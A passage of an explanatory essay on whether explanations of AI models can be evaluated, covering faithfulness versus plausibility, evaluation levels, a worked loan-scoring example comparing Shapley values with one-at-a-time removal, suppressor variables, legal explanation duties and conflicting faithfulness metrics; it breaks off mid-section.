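# Can explanations of AI models be evaluated? Adequacy, similarity and incomplete prior knowledge

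## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation of an AI model?

An explainability method is a procedure that takes an AI model, and usually one input to it, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Developers use these accounts to find errors in a model, clinicians to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and lenders to tell people why they did not get a loan. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an application must send an adverse action notice, a short list of the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that, under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it is good enough for uses like these.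 Researchers disagree about how to do that, and partly about what "good enough" means.

### Kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses the example of LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. A rationale is a subset of the input identified as the important part, without scores. People often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the k features with the highest scores, called the top-k features.

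Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output ("with fewer recent credit applications, you would have got the loan"). Some models write a natural-language explanation along with the answer, as language models do when they set out a chain of thought, and sometimes a separate model writes one afterwards. Other explanations describe a network's internal parts. Sparse autoencoders break the network's activity into recurring patterns that researchers try to match with human concepts, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the components compute.

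Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted topics in 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, made up 31%, mechanistic interpretability 19% and feature attribution 18%, with some overlap. But 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Work on evaluation also favours feature attribution. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation criteria, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 25 groups of criteria that apply to feature attributions and only two that anyone had used on natural-language explanations.

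### The missing answer key

Testing a model's predictions is conceptually easy. The developer holds back some examples with known answers, runs the model on them and counts how often it is right. For a loan model, the answer is whether the borrower repaid, which can be observed independently of the model. Testing explanations the same way would require a reference explanation for every input, meaning the explanation that counts as correct, and nobody has these. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can yield something resembling it.

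Experts can label images, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood a model well enough to write a list of correct explanations would not need the explanations. This argument assumes that people don't understand the model, so it should weaken as researchers learn more about how a given model works. Even with full knowledge of the model, no single explanation would be correct for everyone, because users want different things. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) give the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may prefer a detailed explanation for safety's sake, while the driver needs one short enough to take in at the wheel.

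A strange-looking explanation is hard to interpret when we don't already know what the model relied on. Suppose a model labels a photograph "husky" and the heat map highlights the snow. The explainability method may have failed, or it may have worked and the model really did rely on the snow. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person looking at the picture cannot tell which. The reverse case is worse, because a faulty method could highlight the dog and so reassure people about a model that relies on the snow.

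### Faithfulness and plausibility

The husky example depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted the field to stop blurring. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, which depends largely on how well it agrees with what they already believe or know about the subject. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce the sort of thing people write, but nothing in the training ties its text to the model's actual computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for instance, a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning.

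Their best example is an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. The explanations are useful even though they are always false, since the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answer. No real method can tell in advance when the model is wrong, but false explanations could help users in the same way if there is some correlation between how sensible they look and how often the model is right.

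A faithful explanation can look implausible. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) observe that a model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, so an accurate explanation of it will look nonsensical. Evaluators who mark that explanation down for looking wrong are rejecting the one that could have exposed the fault. User satisfaction can also mislead evaluators. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness, so a study that compares a new method with no explanation will usually make the method look better than it is.

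Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of the explanation nor human-provided labels. They also argued that faithfulness should be measured by degree. An explanation simplifies the model and therefore loses something, so a search for counterexamples will eventually turn up some for every method. Users need to know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and type of input. How to measure this is a separate question, and the formulas now in use can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

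### Three levels of evaluation

Evaluations also differ in how close they come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts them into three levels that most later work has adopted.

At the top level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, the intended users do their actual work. Radiologists might try out software that marks fractures in X-rays and includes explanations, while the experimenters measure how good their diagnoses are. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the results held to a demanding standard, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.

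Radiologists' time is expensive, so human-grounded tests use laypeople and a simpler task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or use an input and its explanation to predict the model's output. They might also be given the output and asked what change to the input would alter that output. An explanation is less likely to do well on the last two tasks just by looking convincing, because participants have to get the model's behaviour right.

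Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. They measure a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people follow shallow trees more easily. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of model, since otherwise nobody knows whether the proxy reflects quality.

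Doshi-Velez and Kim call success at the top level, on the real task, strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the punctuation-mark system would also succeed. This may not matter much for fracture software. If the radiologists miss fewer fractures, a heat map is useful even if it is really a disguised confidence signal. It matters more for a rejected borrower, whose notice is supposed to state what the lender's model scored. A false notice fails to do that, even if the borrower finds it helpful.

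### How often anyone checks

For years, many researchers did very little to test their explainability methods. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced such a method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence (a few examples that looked reasonable). About 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies recruited domain experts, so about one paper in twenty involved them. Among the papers with quantitative tests, 73 measured only one property, most often plausibility, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs.

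In the newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claim to test faithfulness and 11% include user studies. Comparing these figures with the earlier ones does not reliably show a trend, because the two counts selected papers differently and a language model read the papers for the newer one (it agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks). The newer count also includes papers that claim to test faithfulness regardless of how good their tests were. The practitioners in the same work seem less confident about evaluation than the papers would suggest. Fifteen of the 34 said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

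From 362 publications, Dembinsky and colleagues collected over 400 criteria for evaluating explanations that need no human participants, and merged them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly target faithfulness and 12 target plausibility, while others concern brevity, stability or computing time. Few come with a threshold above which an explanation counts as good. Because the correct explanation is usually unknown, the criteria in the largest group, which come from 119 publications, compare explanations with expected answers supplied by annotated or synthetic datasets.

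### One loan model, two explanations

All this might suggest that the trouble lies in the size and opacity of modern networks. A model that fits on one line shows otherwise. It comes from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, and it looks at four facts about a loan applicant, each of them 1 if present and 0 if not: a short credit history (H), high utilization, meaning that the applicant has drawn most of the available credit (U), a delinquency, or missed payment (D), and recent credit inquiries (Q). The score is

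s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q

Here s is how much higher the applicant's log-odds of denial are than those of an approved baseline applicant who has none of the four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of denial by about 2.7. The interaction term 4HU adds 4 only when a short history and high utilization occur together.

An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5. Which features are responsible?

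One way to find out is to remove the features one at a time, replacing each with its value in the baseline input, here 0, while the other three stay as they are. Setting H, the short history, to 0 makes the product HU 0 and lowers the score from 9.5 to 5.5, so H gets 4. The same method gives 4 for U, 3 for D and 2.5 for Q.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, work in the other direction. We start from the baseline applicant and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. We credit each feature with the resulting rise in the score, averaged over every possible order. Four features have 24 orders. D adds 3 and Q adds 2.5 in all of them. H adds 4 in the 12 orders where U has already switched and 0 in the other 12, so it averages 2. U also averages 2, because it adds 4 only when H has already switched.

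| Feature | Shapley value | Fall in score when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history (H) | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization (U) | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries (Q) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 |

Both columns are correct, and they differ only because of the interaction. If the model had 2H + 2U in place of 4HU, the two methods would agree on every feature. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the task is straightforward for additive models but not once features interact.

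Shapley values seem better on the arithmetic, because they divide up the 9.5 exactly, whereas one-at-a-time removal counts the joint effect twice. Removal can also miss an effect. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied whenever *either* H or U was present. Removing just one of them would change nothing, so both would score 0, while their Shapley values would still be 2 each. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose SHAP framework applies Shapley values to model predictions, also proved that these values are the only additive attribution with a certain set of desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists them: the contributions add up to the output, a feature that does not differ from the baseline gets zero, and if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model, whatever other features are present,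 its attribution is at least as large there.

However, the theorem assumes that someone has already decided how to score the model with only some of the features present, which here means choosing a baseline applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) cautions that an allocation that adds up perfectly does not show that the choice of baseline was appropriate. It also does not show that the applicant needs an allocation at all.

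The difference matters when the lender has to write a notice with room for two reasons. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed picking reasons by Shapley values with a baseline, which for this applicant gives delinquency and inquiries. One-at-a-time removal gives short credit history and high utilization. Suppose the utilization figure was a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the Shapley notice. But as Shanklin and colleagues point out, that notice would give the applicant no reason to check the utilization figure.

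We already know everything about how this model works, so better access to it would not help us choose between the two explanations. Which one is adequate for the rejected applicant? How similar are they, given that they agree exactly on two of the four features but share none of their top two? And could an experienced loan officer choose between them, when the officer's knowledge is incomplete and is about borrowers rather than this model?

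## What would make an explanation adequate?

Both explanations of the rejected loan application came from correct arithmetic, so correct arithmetic alone doesn't make an explanation adequate. Some researchers say an explanation must be true of the model, and others say it must be true of the part of the world the model makes predictions about. Others start with what a particular person needs to understand or do, and the law has its own requirements. Philosophers debated what makes an explanation adequate long before anyone asked this about AI, and parts of the current dispute repeat that debate.

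### Deriving the output

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set a strict standard in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the thing we want explained, and they gave four conditions of adequacy. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include a general law that the argument needs, have empirical content (meaning that experiment or observation could test them), and be true.

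An explanation of the loan model's score can meet these conditions if we treat the scoring formula as a law, though Hempel and Oppenheim had scientific laws in mind. The formula and the fact that the applicant has all four problems together imply a score of 9.5. Anyone can check the derivation, and nothing in it is false. But the explanation consists of the whole formula and the whole application, so it doesn't help a lender who has room for only two reasons.

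The conditions also allow arguments that derive a cause from its effect. Given the angle of the sun, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. The height explains the shadow and not the reverse, but Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that accounts based on logical implication cannot capture this difference. In the loan example, only an applicant with all four problems can score 9.5, so the score implies high utilization, but it doesn't explain why the applicant has drawn so much credit.

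Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* that philosophers came to consider Hempel and Oppenheim's model fatally flawed. They list five families of theory that have competed to replace it. Of these, only causal realism, which explains an event by describing the chain of causes and effects, doesn't tailor the explanation to whoever receives it.

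### The causal model as the answer key

Causal accounts avoid the flagpole problem because a cause isn't interchangeable with its effect. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, goes further and argues that a reference explanation does exist, namely the true causal model of the system being asked about, although it is hard to obtain.

On this view, we first have to identify which system a question is about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about causes in the world, whereas a question about feature weights is about causes inside the AI model. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision and what would have changed it. In each case, Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model predicts.

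This would give explanation research a definite standard of correctness. Karimi also offers a proof that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all such questions, assuming among other things that there are no unmeasured common causes. But the proof depends largely on the definition, which already equates the correct answer with the causal model's answer. In practice, the true causal model of the world is also rarely known, and observational data alone cannot identify it.

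For questions about the loan score, we do have the causal model, because we can use the formula to work out how any change to the inputs affects the score. We can compute both explanations from it. High utilization gets 4 if we ask how much correcting that one entry would change the score, and 2 if we ask for its average contribution. The causal model gives the right answer to each question, but the lender still has to decide which question to answer in the applicant's notice.

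### A feature that only cancels noise

Truth about the model and truth about the world can come apart in a model with just two features. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity y. One feature is y plus some noise, and the other is a reading of the noise alone, which is unrelated to y:

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers y exactly. If y is 3 and the noise is 5, then x₁ is 8, x₂ is 5 and the model outputs 3. With a baseline of 0 for both features, Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal both assign contributions of 8 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. Yet x₂ alone provides no information about y. A feature that improves predictions without being predictive by itself is called a suppressor variable.

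In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that x₂ should not count as important for most of the purposes people have in mind. They use this example with one sign reversed, along with a more realistic one in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. In the more realistic example, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c(s₁/s₂) for each unit of weight on x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If c is 0.8 and x₁ is twice as noisy as x₂, the weight on x₂ is −1.6, so the feature with no relation to the target gets the larger weight in absolute value.

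Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model, like a good doctor, may use age to work out whether a reading is unusual. An attribution can then give age a high score, and a doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease may conclude that the model is untrustworthy. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns of this mistake.

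Haufe and colleagues propose the "statistical association property" as a minimum requirement. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations lack it. Shapley values also lack it, although this result may depend on how we define a feature's absence. The problem arises even with simple models such as x₁ − x₂. The usual tests of faithfulness don't detect this problem because they check whether removing an important feature makes the model perform worse, and removing x₂ does.

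The obvious reply is that an attribution describes the model, not the data. If we change x₂ from 5 to 0 and leave x₁ alone, the output rises from 3 to 8, so the model uses x₂, and an explanation that gave x₂ zero attribution would be false. Although x₂ is independent of y on its own, it is informative once we know x₁. When x₁ is 8, learning that x₂ is 5 lets us infer that y is 3. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses in order to drop the rest, and that developer needs an explanation that includes x₂.

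I think the reply succeeds as an account of what attributions mean, but attributions understood this way lose many of the uses people want them for. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use sex to predict job performance, or to remove the influence of sex from some other feature. A regulator would want to know which, but the weight is compatible with both.

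Even "changing x₂ changes the output" is ambiguous. It is true if someone edits only x₂ in the model's input. But if the noise itself changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

It is unclear how often this matters. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, whereas *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* calls their practical effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Still, we can't tell from the loan model's formula, which gives recent inquiries a weight of 2.5, whether people with many inquiries default more often or whether the inquiries merely correct for something in another feature. We would need the data on borrowers to find out.

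The rejected applicant may not care about this, because what the lender scored is a fact about the model. It would matter to an applicant who asked how to avoid defaulting. Haufe and colleagues point out that advice based on a model's output ("increase your salary") usually assumes that the real risk will fall along with the score. That assumption can be wrong. For example, treating a symptom can change a diagnostic model's output without affecting the disease.

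### What the person already knows

An explanation can be true of both the model and the world and still tell its recipient nothing new. For Halpern and Pearl, this disqualifies it. They define explanation relative to what someone already knows, which they represent as the set of situations that the person considers possible. In the simplest case, the person knows how causes work in general but not which facts hold. A fact then explains an event for that person under four conditions:

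1. The event occurred in every situation the person considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where the proposed fact holds, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
3. The explanation contains no unnecessary parts.
4. The person considers it possible that the fact holds and possible that it doesn't.

Their example of the general idea is Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, and neither explanation would help the other person.

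The second condition is demanding, and Halpern and Pearl relax it, using the example of Victoria, who has a suntan. We would normally accept "she took a holiday in the Canary Islands" as an explanation. But if we also think it possible that the islands were cloudy and she got her tan at a salon, the holiday alone fails the second condition, because in that situation it happened but did not cause the tan. The complete explanation is that she went to the Canaries and it was sunny there.

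They call the holiday a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that the proposed fact was a sufficient cause, among the situations in which that fact holds. If the chance of sun is 0.9, given that Victoria went to the Canaries and is tanned, the holiday has a goodness of 0.9. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1.

A partial explanation can have high goodness and still explain hardly anything. Oxygen, for example, is a very good partial explanation of a forest fire for someone who thinks there is a slim chance that some other gas was involved. Halpern and Pearl therefore also consider explanatory power, which in its simplest version is how probable the explanation would have made the event before anyone observed it.

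This approach offers a way to handle the interaction in the loan model. In another of the examples, two arsonists drop matches in a forest that burns only if both matches are lit. Each arsonist is a cause of the fire. But if we think that lightning or a campfire might have started it instead, and we don't know who lit what, then the explanation is the two arsonists together, not either one alone. Short credit history and high utilization are like the two matches, since neither adds anything to the score without the other. By the same reasoning, the lender should give them as one joint reason, and would then not have to choose between assigning 2 to each and assigning 4 to each.

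*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (2021), by Nicholas Asher, Soumya Paul and Chris Russell, also starts from the person receiving the explanation. Exact logical explanations of a model are often too complex for people to grasp, so they ask what would be good enough. They say this depends on the "conundrum" that led the person to ask. They also warn that a counterfactual explanation is partial and can hide a bias. Suppose that an applicant would have got the loan with lower utilization, but would also have got it if she were a man. A lender who mentions only utilization has told the truth, but the explanation is inadequate if she asked because she suspected discrimination.

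A lender can't easily find out what each applicant knows or suspects, and must usually send everyone the same kind of notice. A more basic objection is that a false explanation can meet this standard, because the basic definition in Halpern and Pearl refers only to what the person considers possible. They say it would be easy to require that the explanation also be true, and I don't see how we could do without that requirement for AI models. Otherwise an applicant with mistaken ideas about lending might get an explanation that counted as adequate but was wrong about the model.

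### Scoring the questions answered

Sovrano and Vitali tried to measure adequacy by computer, using a combination of two philosophical ideas. One is Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, such as replacing warmth with temperature. Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful and similar enough to the old one to be used for many of the same purposes.

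Sovrano and colleagues argue that information does something comparable when it makes a thing explainable, so they adapt Carnap's criteria. Similarity becomes the number of relevant aspects covered and the amount of detail about them. Exactness becomes clarity and pertinence, and fruitfulness becomes usefulness in producing further explanations. They deliberately leave out truth, on the grounds that science contains high-quality explanations that turned out to be wrong.

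The other idea comes from Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining means answering a question with the intention of producing understanding. A computer can't easily detect an intention, so Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, instead test whether a text also answers other basic questions about the subject, such as why, how, what and when. "I am good" answers "How are you doing?" but explains nothing. "I am happy because I just got a paper accepted" begins to explain, because it also answers a why question.

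Their score, the Degree of Explainability, works as follows. Someone lists the aspects of the subject that need explaining, and the software pairs each aspect with each type of question ("Why angina?", "What is angina?"). It then splits the text into small units, roughly one clause each, and removes near-duplicates. A language model turns each unit and each question into a vector, and the similarity between the vectors serves as an estimate of how well the unit answers the question. For a given aspect a and question type q, the software adds up all the similarities that reach a threshold, which Sovrano and Vitali set at 0.15. Calling that sum P(q, a), the average score is

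Average degree = (1 / (|Q| × |A|)) × Σ P(q, a)

where |Q| is the number of question types, |A| is the number of aspects, and the sum runs over every pairing of the two. For a list of aspects to do with heart disease, the sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29. A sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0.

Sovrano and Vitali tested the score on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. With one of the two language models they tried, adding the output of an explainability method to the credit system's page raised its score from 0.46 to 1.52. They then drew on two earlier user studies. In the credit study, 51 people saw the basic page with the explainability method's output, and 52 used a richer system that also let them click through to explanations drawn from 58 web pages. The heart study divided 89 students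 among a similar basic page and three richer systems. Everyone took a multiple-choice quiz. The score was much higher for the richer systems (18.75 against 1.19 for credit, and 21.59 against 0.21 for heart disease), and their users did significantly better on the quiz questions that couldn't be answered from the basic page.

Sovrano and Vitali conclude that a higher degree of explainability makes explanations more effective. The evidence for this seems weak to me. The comparison covered only questions whose answers were missing from the basic page and present in the extra material, so we would expect the extra material to help. The score is a sum, so it tends to grow with the amount of relevant text, and the richer systems had about a hundred times as much information. The three richer heart systems drew on the same material and had the same score, so the studies did not test whether the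 score can rank two explanations of similar length. Many of the questions, such as "What are the symptoms of high blood pressure?", were also not about the AI model.

The score also assumes that the text is correct. A notice citing the applicant's delinquency and inquiries would probably score about the same as one citing short credit history and high utilization, and so would one citing two reasons the lender had made up. The Degree of Explainability may be a reasonable check on whether documentation covers the topics it should, but it can't help us choose between two accounts of a decision.

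### Usefulness and legal duty

Another standard is whether the explanation helps someone do something. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable only if their recipients can understand and act on them, and they give examples of true explanations that fail this standard. A counterfactual may describe the model perfectly, but an applicant can't act on it if the change it requires is being younger. A heat map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found in a mammogram, but provide no information about risk factors or what to do next.

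Usefulness is an attractive standard because we can observe it, although it is difficult to test properly. But a false explanation can also be useful, as with the invented punctuation-mark system. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. For most other purposes, they require faithfulness as well as whatever else the task demands.

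The law can require an explanation even when nobody would act on it. The EU's data protection regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

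The Court added that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. That rules out the kind of explanation that best fits Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For our loan applicant, this points towards the explanation based on removing one feature at a time. She would also need to know the lender's cutoff, because whether correcting the utilization figure would change the decision depends on it.

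A separate provision of the EU's AI Act, Article 86, covers people adversely affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right would apply from 2 August 2026.

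Article 86 is partly about the procedure around the model, which no attribution method would reveal. For example, if one lender's staff always follow the score and another's often overrule it, the two lenders owe applicants different explanations even if they use the same formula.

An advantage of a legal duty is that someone has the authority to decide whether an explanation meets it. But the answer depends on the jurisdiction, since American rules on adverse action notices differ from European ones. Compliance also seems to be a minor concern for many users of explainability methods. Only 8.8% of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named it as a goal, while 58.8% wanted to increase trust.

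### Foundations and purposes

Researchers can choose among many standards of adequacy to suit their purpose, and several papers from 2026 object to how the field has used this freedom. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the explainability papers they examined proposed a new method, while only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. Haufe and colleagues make a similar complaint about LIME. Its inventors never defined which features would be the correct ones to highlight, and if a feature counts as important just because LIME highlights it, LIME can't be wrong about importance.

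Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no clear signal of progress, so more methods may only add to the confusion. This is a good answer to a defender of the current approach who might point out that deep learning also began with methods that worked and acquired its theory later. In deep learning, anyone could see whether predictions were getting better.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, are more radical. They consider it paradoxical to explain an opaque model after the fact in order to make users trust it. They argue that if an explanation were completely faithful to the model, the model would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. Any explanation of a model that is still opaque must therefore be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs against established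 knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain its internals. They accept technical analysis of models, provided that nobody presents it as an explanation of the world.

I think the paradox confuses being true with being complete. "If your utilization had been low, your score would have been 4 points lower" is a tiny part of the truth about the loan model, but it is entirely true. Even a transparent model needs explaining. We have had the loan formula from the start, and the applicant still needs to be told something shorter. Afroogh and colleagues restrict their argument to complex systems, where we often can't check whether the short statement is true. That is a serious problem of evidence, but not a paradox. Verifying outputs, however well done, doesn't give a rejected applicant any reasons.

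The other calls for foundations are compatible with the view that adequacy is relative to purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions based on an explanation's purpose, and ask researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom. Haufe and colleagues compare a regulator checking for discrimination, a physician worried about biologically irrelevant features, and a developer pruning unused inputs, and conclude that no single explanation could serve all three. They expect several notions of correctness, each with its own formal definition. Even Karimi, who believes in a single ground truth, begins by sorting questions by what the person wants to know.

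These authors reject leaving the purpose vague. Once someone has stated the purpose, an explanation can be right or wrong for it. If the applicant wants to know which single correction would lower the score most, short credit history and high utilization tie, and a notice that lists delinquency and inquiries is inadequate. If an auditor wants the 9.5 points divided into parts that add up to the total, then of the two columns, only the Shapley values do this.

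In practice, people often choose the method first. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked practitioners why they had chosen a particular explainability method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% its popularity, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

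## Can faithfulness be turned into a single score?

Practitioners would have less reason to choose an explainability method for its documentation if they could look up how faithful its explanations are. Researchers have proposed many scores of faithfulness, and most involve changing part of the input, running the model again, and checking the new output against the explanation. This procedure doesn't specify what result to expect if the explanation is accurate, which is why the scores conflict.

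### Four formulas

The simplest formulas apply to rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each answer. They also proposed two ways to test whether a model really relied on the passages that a method picks out. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original output and R the rationale:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

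sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the rationale made the model much less confident. It tests the claim that the output *depends on* these features. For sufficiency, however, a low value is good. It means that the rationale alone keeps the model's confidence up, which supports the claim that these features are *enough*. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into rationales by taking its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and average the results.

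Two other formulas use the attribution's numbers directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity:

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. In the loan model, removing a feature means changing it from 1 to 0, so the first term is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better, because it means the attributions more accurately predict how many points the score will fall.

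Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead:

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x without S))

The correlation is calculated across groups of features S of the same size. A high correlation is a weaker claim than a low infidelity, because the attributions only have to rise and fall with the model's responses. Doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged but could make the infidelity much worse.

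### Opposite verdicts on the loan model

The applicant with all four problems scores 9.5. Suppose a rationale may contain two features. (ERASER uses probabilities, but a higher log-odds always means a higher probability, so using log-odds can't change which of two rationales does better on either formula.)

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
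| Short history and delinquency (H, D) | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history and inquiries (H, Q) | 6.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries (D, Q) | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history and high utilization (H, U) | 4 | 5.5 |

Removing H and D lowers the score by 7 points, because it disables both the interaction and the delinquency penalty. Removing D and Q lowers it by only 5.5, so H and D rank higher on comprehensiveness. But keeping only H and D leaves 3 points, since a short history adds nothing without high utilization. Keeping only D and Q leaves 5.5, so they rank higher on sufficiency.

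The bottom row is also surprising. H and U are the two features that lower the score most when removed individually, yet removing them together lowers it less than removing any other pair. Once one of them is gone, removing the other doesn't change the score.

Similar reversals occur with real models. ERASER compares attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word. Gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency in five, though many of the gaps were small. LIME beat both methods on both criteria in six of the seven datasets, so the criteria can agree when one method is well ahead.

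The formulas for attributions have a further complication, because someone must decide how many features to remove at a time. The two attributions from the loan example score as follows:

| Criterion | Features removed at a time | Shapley values | One-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (low is good) | One | 2 | 0 |
| Infidelity (low is good) | Two | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Infidelity (low is good) | All four | 0 | 16 |
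| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | One | −0.75 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Two | 0.45 | −0.34 |

One-at-a-time removal scores perfectly when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the explanation. Shapley values have perfect infidelity when the evaluator removes every feature, because they add up to 9.5, the total change in the model's output. When the evaluator removes more than one feature but not all of them, the two methods tie on infidelity, but Shapley values have the better correlation.

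Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. One-at-a-time removal has the lowest possible infidelity when the changes set single features to zero, the gradient does when the changes are infinitesimal, and Shapley values do when the changes remove groups of features, weighted in a particular way. They treat this as a strength, since new kinds of change lead to new explainability methods. But an evaluator who picks the changes may also have determined which method scores best.

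### One form for eight criteria

Shanklin and colleagues set out to locate exactly where such criteria differ. They write each one in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

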